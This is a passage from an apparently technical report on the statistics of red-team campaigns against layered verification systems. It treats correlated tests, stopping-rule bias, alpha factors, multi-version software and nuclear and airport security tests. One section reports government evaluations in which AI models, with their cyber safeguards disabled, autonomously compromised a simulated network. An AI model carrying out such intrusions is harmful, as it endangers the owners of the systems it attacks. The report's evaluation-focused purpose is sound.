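If forty independent campaigns produce no joint evasion, the upper limit on the joint evasion rate is 7%. If four teams run the forty campaigns, also without a joint evasion, treating them as seven independent campaigns gives a limit of about 34%. That figure is rough because the formula for effective sample size is meant for averages, not for records with no joint evasions. If the teams' success rates follow a beta distribution, the exact limit is about 24%, more than three times the limit for independent campaigns.

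Adding a team costs more than giving an existing team another campaign, since somebody has to recruit and brief it. If adding a team costs C and each campaign costs c, the most informative use of a fixed budget is to give each team about

√((C/c) × (1 − ρ)/ρ)

campaigns. With a correlation of 0.5 and a team that costs as much to add as four campaigns, this comes to two campaigns per team. The difficulty is that nobody knows ρ in advance, and four teams are too few to estimate it well.

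Doubts about independence can even turn a long clean record into bad news. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, studied software that passes every test. In their model, x is the probability that the software fails on any one test and λ is the probability that a failure is followed by another. The probability of passing n tests in a row is

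(1 − x) × (1 − (1 − λ)x/(1 − x))^(n − 1).

If the tests are independent, λ equals x and the probability reduces to (1 − x)^n, which shrinks as n grows. If λ is 1, every test repeats the result of the first, and the probability stays at 1 − x however many tests there are.

Salako and Zhao apply conservative Bayesian inference, which uses the least favorable prior, to a target of one failure in 10,000 demands, taken from the assessment of the Sizewell B nuclear plant in Britain. In their example, the assessors see a 5% chance that the tests are positively correlated. As the software passes more tests, their confidence that it meets the target rises and then falls toward zero. Salako and Zhao prove that this happens if the assessors see any chance of positive correlation, however small. Allowing for negative correlation has almost no effect.

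A simplified example shows why. Suppose analysts consider three explanations for the results of joint campaigns:

- a joint evasion rate of 1%, with independent campaigns (75% probability)
- a rate of 20%, with independent campaigns (20%)
- a rate of 10%, with every campaign repeating the result of the first (5%)

The table gives the probability that the rate is below 10%, meaning that the first explanation is right, after clean records of different lengths.

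| Campaigns without a joint evasion | Probability that the rate is below 10% |
|---|---|
| 0 | 75% |
| 10 | 91% |
| 20 | 93% |
| 50 | 91% |
| 100 | 86% |
| 300 | 45% |

The first 20 campaigns almost rule out the 20% rate. As more campaigns pass without a joint evasion, the record begins to count against the 1% rate too, because 300 independent campaigns at that rate have only a 5% chance of producing none. If every campaign repeats the first, the chance of producing none is 90%, so this explanation becomes more likely. Confidence in the 1% rate would begin to fall later if the analysts had less doubt about independence, but it would still fall.

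One joint evasion in the 300 campaigns would reassure these analysts, because it would show that the campaigns do not all repeat each other and would fit a rate of 1% far better than a rate of 20%. Salako and Zhao found the same effect in a second paper, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), where an assessor of self-driving cars could be more confident after seeing a few failures than after seeing none.

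That paper also describes an exception. If the assessor sees a real chance that the software has no faults, a clean record cannot drive confidence to zero, because faultless software passes any number of tests. An assessor who is 70% sure the software is faultless and has a 5% doubt about positive correlation would end up about 93% confident. A similar belief would be hard to justify for verification layers, since it would mean that no attack could get past all of them.

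The result depends on the least favorable prior, and few analysts would believe that 300 campaigns all repeated the first. But a long clean record should still prompt them to look for flaws in the testing. Salako and Zhao suggest that the tests may have been too easy for the software or that the testers may have missed failures. In a red-team exercise, the equivalents would be attacks that any layer could detect and evasions that the organizers scored as detections. Checking for these problems and using different teams and scenarios would justify more confidence than running another hundred similar campaigns.

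### Would AI agents make campaigns cheap?

AI agents might be able to run far more campaigns than human red teams can. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) describes tests on a simulated computer network with no deliberately planted way in. Two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised the network without human help in every completed run.

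*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the median successful run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. At these prices, the 299 campaigns needed to support a limit of 1% would cost about $50,000 to $130,000 in model usage.

The price of a run would not include most of a verification campaign's cost. AISI spent five months designing, building and securing its network. A test of verification layers would also need chips, network taps, sensors and people to respond to the alarms. Agents could attack the layers' software in a simulation at little cost, but this would not show whether a real engineer would report a secret project. Using agents would therefore save money mainly on the technical layers.

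Repeated runs of one model are also not independent campaigns. Runs can differ because the model makes some random choices, but they all start with the same knowledge and blind spots. AISI's *Optimal stopping*, which describes a tool for deciding when a model has had enough test runs, calls such data "nested" because runs belong to tasks, and tasks belong to a model with particular settings. The tool uses a hierarchical statistical model, which estimates a separate success rate for each task while combining information across tasks. Analysts of red-team campaigns could do the same with results from several AI models.

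AISI's network test shows how strong the correlation can be, since all completed runs by the same model had the same result. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The 12 successes imply with 95% confidence that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeds in at least 78% of runs on this network. But all the runs together provide little more evidence about attackers in general than three trials would, and perhaps less because the same company made all three models.

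Suppose AISI had run only GPT-5.6 Sol, 299 times, and it had failed each time. The formula for independent campaigns would have given an upper limit of 1% on the success rate, yet the next model would have succeeded in every completed run.

Results vary more when a task is near the limit of what a model can do. AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, succeeded in three of ten attempts on an easier network. More runs would have made the estimate of that model's success rate more precise, but they would not have shown what a different attacker could do.

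Repeating a campaign cannot correct errors in its setup either. Constantin mentions a misconfiguration in the test of GPT-6.2 Astra, and such a fault can affect every run in the same way.

Organizers could save money by limiting the computation an agent may use in each run, but this can make the agent a weaker attacker. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising such limits changes agents' measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks they can solve. A hundred runs that stop early may therefore be less informative about a well-funded violator than ten runs that last for days.

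The formula for dividing a budget between teams also applies to AI models. Suppose preparing another model, with its own tools and instructions, costs as much as 100 runs. With a correlation of 0.5, the organizers should run each model about ten times. With a correlation of 0.9, which is closer to what AISI's test suggests, they should run each one only about three times and spend the rest of the money on attackers that differ more from each other.

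## How does the design of the exercise bias the estimate?

Running more campaigns reduces random error but not bias from the design of the exercise. This bias can come from when the organizers stop, what they record, whom they recruit or what they forbid. Some of these choices make the layers look worse than they are, and others make them look better.

### Stopping at the first joint evasion

Organizers may want to stop as soon as one red team has evaded every layer, because that shows it can happen. But if they do, and they estimate the joint evasion rate as one success divided by the number of campaigns, the estimate will be much too high on average.

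Suppose the true rate is 10%. One exercise in ten will then end with its first campaign and give an estimate of 100%, and another 9% will end with the second and give an estimate of 50%. Exercises that happen to last for 20 or 30 campaigns give estimates of 5% or 3%. These are too low by only a few percentage points, so they cannot balance the high ones. If the true rate is q, the average estimate is

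q/(1 − q) × ln(1/q),

which is 26% when q is 10%. When q is 1%, the average is 4.7%, nearly five times the true rate.

Organizers can avoid this bias by fixing the number of campaigns in advance. If they prefer to stop after a set number of joint evasions, r, they can estimate the rate as (r − 1)/(N − 1), where r is at least two and N is the number of campaigns run. This estimate equals the true rate on average. With r = 3 and a true rate of 10%, the uncorrected estimate, 3/N, would average 13.9%.

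A stopping rule can also make the layers look better than they are. Twenty-nine campaigns without a joint evasion support an upper limit of 10% on the joint evasion rate. An organizer who wanted to report that limit could keep running campaigns until 29 in a row had passed without a joint evasion, then report only those. If the true rate were 10%, this would take about 200 campaigns on average, and red teams would evade both layers in about 20 of them.

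A Bayesian update on the full record gives the same result under either stopping rule. Suppose the first joint evasion comes in the tenth campaign. The probability of this record is proportional to q(1 − q)⁹, whether the organizers planned to run ten campaigns or to stop at the first success. A Beta(1, 9) prior for q becomes Beta(2, 18) in both cases. *Rejection Odds and Rejection Ratios* (2015) explains, for two competing hypotheses, that the stopping rule makes some records especially likely under both hypotheses and therefore favors neither. The prior also moderates the effect of a lucky early success. If the very first campaign succeeds, the posterior mean is 18%, well below the 100% observed rate.

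This doesn't mean that Bayesian estimates are accurate under every stopping rule. Hendriksen, de Heide and Grünwald (2018), in *Optional Stopping with Bayes Factors*, separate three claims that people often confuse:

- the posterior does not depend on the stopping rule
- the posterior is right on average if the true rates vary as the prior assumes
- the method seldom leads to a false conclusion, even when analysts check the results repeatedly

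They prove versions of all three, but conclude that performance in practice depends heavily on the model, the prior and the purpose of the analysis. For example, if the true rate is 10% and organizers stop at the first joint evasion, the posterior mean averages 12% with the Beta(1, 9) prior and 27% with a uniform prior.

*Why optional stopping can be a problem for Bayesians* (2017) argues that analysts can fully ignore the stopping rule only if their prior represents their own beliefs reasonably well, and that most use default priors instead. *Statistical reform and the replication crisis* (2018) points out that some default priors change with the stopping rule. For example, the Jeffreys prior is Beta(0.5, 0.5) for a fixed number of campaigns but Beta(0, 0.5) for an exercise that stops at the first joint evasion. After one joint evasion in ten campaigns, the posterior mean probability of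 joint evasion is 13.6% with the first prior and 9.5% with the second.

A stopping rule can also be informative, meaning that it should affect what analysts conclude. Suppose the organizers end an exercise on the day an engineer privately warns them that a red team is about to get past both layers. The record contains no joint evasion, but an analyst who knew about the warning would not find this reassuring.

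Omitting campaigns distorts the estimate under any method. Suppose red teams run 40 campaigns and evade both layers in four. With the Beta(1, 9) prior, the posterior mean is 10%. If the organizers discard half of the 36 unsuccessful campaigns as practice runs, the mean rises to 16%. If they instead discard two of the joint evasions because the teams "got lucky", it falls to 6%.

Publishing exercises selectively has the same effect. If the true rate is 5%, 40% of exercises with ten campaigns will produce a joint evasion. If organizers publish only those, the published rates will average 12.5%. To prevent both kinds of omission, organizers can enter every campaign in a shared register before it starts and keep the entry even if the team gives up.

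### Ending a campaign at the first alarm

An organizer might also end each campaign as soon as one layer detects the violation, since the red team has then failed. Suppose red teams run 100 campaigns of one attack each, layers A and B would each miss 30 attacks, and both would miss 15 of the same ones. If a campaign ends whenever A raises an alarm, the organizer sees B's result only for the 30 attacks that A missed.

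| Outcome | Full record | Record if A's alarm ends the campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Both miss | 15 | 15 |
| Only A misses | 15 | 15 |
| Only B misses | 15 | Unknown |
| Neither misses | 55 | Unknown |

The estimate of the joint evasion rate is still correct, at 15%. But B wasn't tested on the other 70 attacks, so its overall miss rate could be anywhere from 15%, if it would have caught them all, to 85%, if it would have missed them all. This means we can't tell from the record whether the layers are independent. They are if B would have missed 35 of the 70. If it would have missed fewer, the layers tend to miss the same attacks, and if more, they tend to miss different ones.

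Analysts who overlook the gap can err in either direction. If they take B's miss rate to be 15/30, or 50%, and multiply it by A's 30%, they get 15%, exactly the observed rate of joint evasion, so the layers appear independent. Any results would produce this match, because the calculation multiplies A's miss rate by the rate at which B misses what A has missed. If they instead count events, the alpha-factor update would overstate dependence. Campaigns in which only B missed never enter the record, so it contains 30 events, half of them joint evasions, whereas the full record has 45, a third of them joint evasions.

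The simplest solution is a silent alarm. Each layer logs its detections with a sealed timestamp, nobody tells the red team or the people running the other layers about them, and the campaign continues to its planned end. For the technical layers, analysts can also replay stored network or power data after the exercise. Interviews are harder to handle this way, because a real inspector who knew about an alarm from the network taps would ask different questions. If the organizers want to know how much such a tip helps, they should test it in separate campaigns, so that one layer's alarms don't change another's results in the main ones.

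If continuing every campaign costs too much, the organizers can continue a random sample. Suppose they continue 28 of the 70 campaigns in which A raised an alarm, and B misses the attack in six of those 28. Scaling up by 70/28 gives an estimate of 15 attacks that only B missed, which matches the full record. The sample must be random, because if they continued only the campaigns that looked promising, B would appear to miss more attacks than it does.

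### Testing together or in turn

Nuclear plants have a similar problem. In simultaneous testing, which the industry calls non-staggered, a plant tests every component in a group in one session. In staggered testing, it tests them one at a time on a schedule, but if one fails, it usually checks the others immediately.

The same pumps can produce different alpha factors under the two schemes. For example, two pumps might each fail alone in 96 of 10,000 rounds of testing and fail together from a shared cause in four. The shared cause then accounts for 4% of each pump's failures. When the pumps take turns, each round contains two tests, one starting with each pump, so the plant has two chances to find a shared failure.

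| Test scheme | Single failures | Double failures | Alpha-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pumps together | 192 | 4 | 0.020 |
| Pumps in turn | 192 | 8 | 0.040 |

Analysts who know only alpha-2 therefore need to know how the plants tested the pumps. The NRC's 1998 guidelines distinguish between the two schemes, and Degonish (2026), in *Developing a Subset of Staggered Alpha Factor Parameter Estimates*, sets out a formula for each. Let Q be the total failure probability of one component and Qₖ the probability that a shared cause disables a particular set of k components out of m. Then

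- for simultaneous tests, Qₖ = k/C(m − 1, k − 1) × (αₖ/αₜ) × Q
- for staggered tests, Qₖ = 1/C(m − 1, k − 1) × αₖ × Q

where C(m − 1, k − 1) is the number of ways to choose k − 1 of the other m − 1 components, and αₜ is α₁ + 2α₂ + … + mαₘ.

For two components, C is 1 and αₜ is 1 + α₂. The fraction of each component's failures that have a shared cause, Q₂/Q, is therefore α₂ for staggered tests and 2α₂/(1 + α₂) for simultaneous ones. With the NRC's generic mean of 0.0205 for α₂, this fraction is 0.0205 for staggered tests and 0.040 for simultaneous ones. The gap widens in larger groups. With the means that Ma and colleagues calculated for six components, the fraction of a component's failures in which all six fail is 0.00048 for staggered tests and 0.0028 for simultaneous ones, nearly six times as high.

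The NRC handbook for risk analysts uses the staggered formula. Degonish recommends the simultaneous formula for all equipment, with a correction to the counts when analysts know that the plants tested in turn. It is hard to choose between them from the data, because failure records generally don't show which testing scheme a plant used, and the generic prior mixes the two. Degonish compares this to Bertrand's paradox, in which the chance that a random chord of a circle exceeds a certain length depends on how one draws the chord.

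Emergency diesel generators are a clearer case, because plants test them in turn and have to check the others within 24 hours of a failure. The data for generators that fail to start contain 145.4 independent failures and one double failure. Without a correction, the posterior mean of alpha-2 is 0.0087. Counting the double failure as half, because staggered tests had two chances to find it, lowers the mean to 0.0057. With the simultaneous formula, the probability that both generators fail to start falls by a third, from 3.8 to 2.5 in 100,000. (The paper prints half of these values, because its calculation leaves out the factor k.)

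*Common Cause Failure Modeling*, by Stott, Britton and colleagues, described the problem at NASA in 2010. NASA's Constellation Program, which was developing spacecraft, let each hardware team choose the formula that fitted its own tests, although all the teams took their alpha factors from the same nuclear data. Some studies then compared two designs using a different formula for each, and the design with the staggered formula appeared safer because of that choice alone. Stott and colleagues recommended using the simultaneous formula everywhere. They added that testing components in turn may have a real benefit that neither formula captures, since different operators may do the tests and one operator's mistake is then less likely to affect every component.

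A joint red-team campaign tests both layers simultaneously, because they face the same attack, so analysts should use the simultaneous formula. In the earlier example of 20 campaigns, three of ten events were joint evasions, A missed seven attacks and B missed six. The staggered formula would put the joint share of the layers' misses at 30%. The simultaneous formula gives 2 × 0.3/1.3, or 46%, which matches the record, where the three joint evasions account for six of the 13 misses.

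Analysts may also need to convert the prior before adding red-team counts to it. If the generic mean of 0.0205 came entirely from staggered tests, the equivalent for joint campaigns would be 0.0205/(2 − 0.0205), or about 0.010. Whether pumps resemble verification layers at all is a larger doubt, but this one is easier to correct.

Taking turns can also help organizers who have to end campaigns at the first alarm. They check A's data first in a randomly chosen half of the campaigns, and B's first in the other half. In the example of 100 campaigns, A and B would each miss about 15 of the 50 attacks they faced first, which gives the organizers a miss rate for each. They would have to count each joint evasion as half an event when calculating alpha-2, as with the generators.

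### Mixing strong and weak teams

Pooling the results of different red teams can create dependence that no single team's results would show. In the earlier example, the skilled half of the teams got past each layer 50% of the time and the other half 10% of the time, and the two layers' misses were independent for any given team. Overall, each layer missed 30% of attacks, but B missed 43% of the attacks that A missed (0.13/0.30). This is because an attack that A misses has an 83% chance of coming from a skilled team, up from 50% for all attacks, and skilled teams are also more likely to get past B.

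This dependence is real if the verifier does not know how skilled a violator would be and considers both skill levels equally likely. A miss by A would then be evidence of a skilled violator, and 13% would be the right estimate for joint evasion. The dependence is an artifact if the mix of teams only reflects who was available for the exercise.

| Share of teams that are skilled | Miss rate of each layer | B's miss rate when A misses | Joint evasion rate |
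|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 10% | 1% |
| 10% | 14% | 24% | 3.4% |
| 50% | 30% | 43% | 13% |
| 90% | 46% | 49% | 22.6% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% | 25% |

The last row is the relevant one for a verifier that expects to face a major state. Against such a violator the layers are independent, but the joint evasion rate is 25%, almost twice the pooled estimate. Including weaker teams in the estimate therefore overstates the dependence between layers and understates the risk of evasion.

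Specialized teams have the opposite effect on estimated dependence. Suppose half of the teams get past A 50% of the time and B 10% of the time, while the other half do the reverse. Each layer again misses 30% of attacks, but joint evasion is only 5%. B misses just 17% of the attacks that A misses, so the layers seem to compensate for each other's weaknesses. A state that employed both kinds of specialist could evade both layers 25% of the time, so organizers should put chip engineers, network experts and people who know how to recruit insiders on the same team.

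Analysts can remove the effect of skill by estimating the coincidences separately for each type of team, using the earlier formula (only A × only B)/neither. The table shows the expected results if each type runs 100 campaigns.

| Teams | Both miss | Only A | Only B | Neither | Expected coincidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Less skilled | 1 | 9 | 9 | 81 | 1 |
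| Pooled | 26 | 34 | 34 | 106 | 10.9 |

Each type of team produces exactly as many joint evasions as coincidence predicts. Only the pooled results show an excess, of 15.1.

In practice nobody can sort teams so neatly, and most teams will run too few campaigns to be analyzed alone. But two campaigns per team are enough to check how often A misses a team's attack in one campaign and B misses the same team's attack in the other. In the example this happens 13% of the time, as often as both layers miss the same attack, so skill explains all of the dependence. If both layers missed the same attack more often than that, some further cause would have to explain the difference. The two campaigns should use different sites and methods, because otherwise a team could exploit the same shared flaw twice and the flaw's effect would look like skill.

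Analysts should also adjust for differences between scenarios. If some sites in an exercise are easy to hide in and others are almost impossible, analysts should compare the layers' misses within each type of site, then weight the types by how likely a violator is to use them.

### Rules of engagement

The organizers' rules for the red teams and defenders can change the estimate as much as any statistical choice. The examples below are invented and show only the direction and possible size of each error.

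Inside information makes evasion easier, and it can also cause both layers to fail together. Suppose teams with a file on what the verifier treats as normal activity evade both layers in 30% of campaigns, and teams without it in 2%. The exercise will then produce an estimate of 30% if every team gets the file and 2% if none does. If the organizers give it to half of the teams at random, they can estimate both rates, and the verifier can weight them by how likely it thinks a violator is to obtain the file. If it puts that chance at 20%, the combined estimate is 7.6%.

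Banning certain tactics usually makes the layers look more effective than they are. Red teams can't threaten real employees or break into a supplier's factory, and few organizers would let them bribe an inspector. These rules inflate the measured performance of the personnel layers most. They also exclude some of the most likely shared causes of failure, such as corrupting an official who handles data from several layers, so the exercise will tend to underestimate both the dependence between layers and the chance of evading them together.

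An umpire can simulate a banned tactic by drawing its outcome at random with a probability agreed beforehand, but the estimated joint evasion rate then depends on that assumed probability. If red teams evade both layers 5% of the time by permitted means, and the umpire gives an attempted bribe a 10% chance of defeating both, the rate rises to 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.05, or 14.5%. Most of that comes from the assumed probability, so analysts should report the rate with and without the simulated tactic.

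Short deadlines create errors in both directions. A team with little time may get past one layer but not both, which makes the layers look less dependent than they are. Suppose a team works on one layer after the other, and the time each takes follows an exponential distribution with a mean of four weeks. With a four-week deadline, the team will get past the first layer 63% of the time and past both 26% of the time. With 12 weeks, the figures are 95% and 80%. Among teams that get past the first layer, the share that also get past the second is therefore 42% with the short deadline and 84% with the long one.

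A short campaign also gives the defenders less time to notice a violation. If a layer has a 10% chance of detecting a prohibited training run in any given week, it will miss a two-week run 81% of the time but a 26-week run only 6% of the time. Organizers should therefore allow months for preparation and run at least some campaigns for as long as a real violation would take. Extrapolating from two weeks to 26 would be risky because it assumes that every week brings a new chance of detection. If the team has found a blind spot, the layer will miss the violation however long it lasts.

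Defenders who expect a test tend to be more alert than usual. Suppose each layer misses 10% of attacks when its staff are alert and 40% when they are inattentive, and that in normal times the staff of both layers are alert together half the time and inattentive together the other half. The joint evasion rate is then 8.5% in normal times but 1% during an announced exercise, when everyone is alert. The exercise also hides the dependence between the layers, because they tend to miss the same attacks only when their staff are inattentive together. An announced exercise can instead bias the estimates upward if staff dismiss suspicious readings as "probably the exercise".

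The organizers can reduce both effects by starting campaigns on random dates over a year or more, without telling the staff. Under an agreement between rivals, an unannounced simulation could be mistaken for a real violation, so a few officials on each side would need to know the schedule and be able to stop the alarm from escalating. These officials should not help run the layers.

Finally, organizers may tell red teams to look for weaknesses that the layers share. This instruction helps teams find flaws, but it makes their results a poor estimate of how common joint evasions are among events. Suppose 20 campaigns with the instruction produce four joint evasions and one single miss, while 20 without it produce three joint evasions and seven single misses. Joint evasions make up 80% of events in the first group and 30% in the second, mainly because the instructed teams dropped any plan that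 would defeat only one layer. The joint evasion rates per campaign are much closer, at 20% and 15%. Organizers can give the instruction to a random half of the teams and report the groups separately. Which group better represents a real violator depends on how that violator would choose its attack.

### A workable design

Suppose organizers can afford 60 red teams. Each team runs two campaigns, since further campaigns by the same team add little information. The organizers assign 15 teams at random to face only A, 15 to face only B, and 30 to face both. Random assignment prevents the strongest teams from ending up in one group by choice. The table shows possible results.

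| Layers in place | Campaigns | A misses | B misses | Both miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A only | 30 | 12 (40%) | | |
| B only | 30 | | 12 (40%) | |
| Both | 60 | 18 (30%) | 18 (30%) | 9 (15%) |

Miss rates from single-layer groups can hide dependence between the layers, because a team that faces both layers has to divide its effort and does worse against each. In the clear-box record of the joint campaigns, each layer missed 30% of attacks. Independent layers with those miss rates would both miss the same attack 9% of the time, but the observed joint evasion rate was 15%, so the layers are dependent. Multiplying the miss rates from the single-layer groups gives 16%, which makes the layers look independent. The single-layer groups are useful for measuring what the verifier gains from a second layer, which here reduces successful evasion from 40% to 15%.

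Analysts can combine all three groups in one Bayesian model. This avoids a problem with classical methods that Littlewood and colleagues describe. If one channel of a safety system passes 100 tests alone and the whole system passes 50, classical methods give less confidence in the system than in the channel, although the system can't be less reliable than either of its parts. A Bayesian model can include that constraint, so tests of A alone also help to limit the estimate for both layers together.

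With the rates in the table, 60 joint campaigns would have only about a 60% chance of detecting the dependence, even if campaigns by the same team were uncorrelated. Making all 120 campaigns joint would raise this to 88%. A verifier that has already decided to install both layers should make them all joint, because clear-box recording of joint campaigns also provides both miss rates.

Before the first campaign, the organizers write down how many campaigns they will run and when the exercise will end. They can add a rule for stopping early, such as when a test endangers real equipment, as long as they keep all results up to that point. They also decide how to count campaigns that a team abandons. Counting these as failures to evade is reasonable if a violator would give up for the same reasons, but not if the team ran out of money. The analysts should therefore check whether the estimate changes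 when they exclude abandoned campaigns.

Different people should score the two layers, so that one umpire's mistake does not produce a false joint evasion. Coding the causes of misses needs even more separation, because analysts who know that both layers failed may look harder for a common explanation. One analyst can reconstruct why A missed an attack without knowing what B did, while another does the same for B. They spend as much effort on single misses as on joint evasions. A third person then compares the two accounts, using the definition of a shared cause that the organizers wrote before the exercise. The first two analysts also each need the red team's full account of how it prepared, because the logs from one layer might not reveal a common origin, such as a stolen file.

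The parties should also agree in advance to publish the results on a fixed date, whatever they are. A government that wants to preserve the agreement has a reason to withhold joint evasions, while one that wants to leave it has a reason to publish only those. The parties can release the counts for each group, the rules of engagement and the number of abandoned campaigns without describing the attacks, since descriptions would help a violator. Inspectors from both sides could keep the detailed records and check that the published counts match the register.

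## What have comparable tests found so far?

Researchers and governments have tested other kinds of redundant protection for decades. The most useful data on dependence come from a software experiment in the 1980s that recorded which of 27 programs failed on each of a million inputs. Government red teams run more realistic tests at nuclear plants and airports, but the agencies publish only overall results and sometimes withhold even those.

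### Independently written programs

Engineers sometimes guard against software errors by having several people write the same program separately. The programs run side by side and the system acts on the majority result, which works best if the programs fail independently. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption directly in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

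Knight and Leveson asked students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine, to write a program for a simple missile-defense system, which reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 random test cases. The sets differed so that the test would not filter out mistakes the programs had in common. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and, for each input, compared each program's 241 results with those of a reference program. They counted any discrepancy or crash as a failure. This was clear-box recording, since they knew which programs had failed on each input.

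The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the average failure rate was 0.07%. If they failed independently with probabilities p₁ to p₂₇, the probability that none would fail on a given input is

P₀ = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p₂₇),

and the probability that exactly one would fail is

P₁ = P₀ × [p₁/(1 − p₁) + p₂/(1 − p₂) + … + p₂₇/(1 − p₂₇)].

If the programs failed independently, the probability that two or more would fail on the same input would be 1 − P₀ − P₁, where P₀ is the probability that none fail and P₁ the probability that exactly one does. With the observed failure rates, this predicts about 127 such inputs in a million. The experiment produced 1,255, about ten times as many, and eight programs failed at once on two of them. The excess was 100 standard deviations, and 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at the 99% level.

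Knight and Leveson also published the number of joint failures for each of the 162 pairs of one Virginia and one Irvine program. The table shows five of these pairs. An event is an input on which at least one of the two programs failed.

| Programs | Failures of each | Joint failures expected if independent | Joint failures observed | Joint share of events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 and 20 | 323 and 936 | 0.3 | 323 | 35% |
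| 7 and 12 | 71 and 427 | 0.03 | 71 | 17% |
| 3 and 20 | 2,297 and 936 | 2.1 | 325 | 11% |
| 6 and 22 | 1,149 and 9,656 | 11 | 15 | 0.1% |
| 3 and 24 | 2,297 and 260 | 0.6 | 0 | 0% |

Program 20 failed every time program 8 did, so as a backup it would have caught none of program 8's errors. Programs 6 and 22 failed together about as often as chance predicts. Over all 162 pairs, joint failures make up 0.9% of events, less than half the mean of the NRC's generic prior for two components. But this average describes hardly any of the pairs, because the two programs never failed together in 126 of them and did so very often in a few others. A prior centered on 0.9% would have been far too low for the pairs that most needed attention.

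Redundancy still reduced failures. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* reports an average failure rate of 0.004% for a majority vote of three programs, about one-eighteenth of the rate for a single program. If the programs had failed independently, the rate would have been about 0.0001%.

Some joint failures occurred because students made the same mistake. For example, the specification required programs to determine whether three points lie on a straight line. They do if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot the second case. One program failed 231 times because of this and another only 37 times, always on inputs where the first failed too. Many other joint failures came from faults that seemed unrelated, sometimes in quite different parts of the programs. An umpire who looked only for the same mistake in both layers could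 therefore miss much of the dependence between them.

### The dispute over the experiment

Most of the criticism came from Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a leading advocate of the method, and three of his former students, John Kelly, Michael Lyu and Mark Joseph. They argued that a more disciplined development process would have removed most of the faults, that the program was too small and that 200 acceptance tests were too few. They also said their own experiments had given different results. In one, which used six programs, only one pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance was identical.

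Knight and Leveson replied that this was a count of matching faults, while independence concerns failures on the same input. Of the five experiments they compared, only theirs and one led by NASA had tested for independence, and both rejected it. The NASA experiment used 20 programs and 921,000 inputs. Kelly was on the NASA team, and he and Knight both co-wrote the resulting paper, *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991).

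The reply makes a convincing case that the programs were dependent, but it doesn't settle how large the effect would be in professional software. Knight and Leveson had said from the start that their result might not extend to other programs. *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (Cai, Lyu and Vouk, 2005) still described the correlation of faults as a matter of debate. More evidence may become available, since Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun using language models to generate many versions of a program at a fraction of the former cost.

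Joseph objected that a joint failure should count only if the programs gave similar wrong answers, because otherwise the system would detect the disagreement. Knight and Leveson counted any failure by a majority, since a system that gives no answer has also failed. Joseph's definition has some appeal for verification, because two layers that both malfunction but give contradictory readings might prompt an inspection, and a red team that caused this would not have evaded them.

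### Mock attacks on nuclear plants

The NRC tests the guards at each US nuclear plant every three years through force-on-force inspections. Inspectors study the site and run tabletop drills on a model of it. Then, with help from active-duty members of US Special Operations Command, they write attack scenarios aimed at the site's likely weaknesses. A mock adversary force carries out the attacks with simulated weapons, trying to reach and "destroy" a target set, which is a combination of equipment whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or drain coolant from the spent fuel. A second guard force defends against the mock attack while the regular one continues to protect the plant.

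The results come from the NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program* for 2024 and its *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025. Both include exercises at a facility that processes nuclear fuel.

| Outcome | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective: the site carried out its protective strategy | 34 | 30 |
| Indeterminate: an anomaly skewed the result | 4 | 0 |
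| Marginal: the attackers disabled part of a target set | 0 | 1 |
| Ineffective: the site did not show that its strategy worked | 0 | 2 |
| Total exercises | 38 | 33 |

From 2018 to 2025, eight exercises were ineffective, with never more than two in a year. The NRC rated the resulting findings as having very low security significance.

Excluding the four indeterminate exercises, two of 67 (3%) were ineffective. If the exercises were independent, the 95% range would be 0.4% to 10%. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because an inspection normally consists of two exercises at the same site. The attackers are limited to the capabilities in the NRC's official description of the threat, so the rate does not apply to stronger attackers.

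These figures measure only how the whole system performed. Suppose attackers had to defeat two layers and succeeded 3% of the time. The layers could be independent and each fail 17% of the time, in which case about 9% of the attacks that defeated at least one layer would defeat both. Or each layer could fail 3% of the time, always together with the other, so that every attack that defeated one would defeat both. The overall success rate would be the same in both cases. If the NRC also published how often each layer failed, analysts could tell the two cases apart.

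The NRC has a good reason not to publish more, since details of a plant's weaknesses would help an attacker. A nonpublic part of the annual report has more information on the exercises, and the inspectors' records may show which defenses failed in each one. The NRC does publish counts of joint failures for pumps and valves, but not for the defenses that protect them.

Future data may be scarcer because the NRC plans to stop running its own exercises after the 2026–2028 inspection cycle and instead observe a single exercise conducted by the plant's operator. The operator would have more influence over how hard the test is.

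### Covert tests of airport screening

Covert tests avoid one weakness of the nuclear exercises, because the staff do not know a test is under way. Investigators from the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) inspector general's office have tried to get mock knives, guns and explosives through airport checkpoints. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2019) counted four sets of covert tests since 2014 of checked baggage, checkpoints and access to secure areas, but the results are classified.

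The official statements about the checkpoint tests contain no failure rates. Inspector General John Roth called the 2015 results "troubling and disappointing" in testimony to the Senate (Roth, 2016). The DHS Office of Inspector General's unclassified summary of the next checkpoint tests (2017) lists vulnerabilities in the screeners' performance, the equipment and the procedures.

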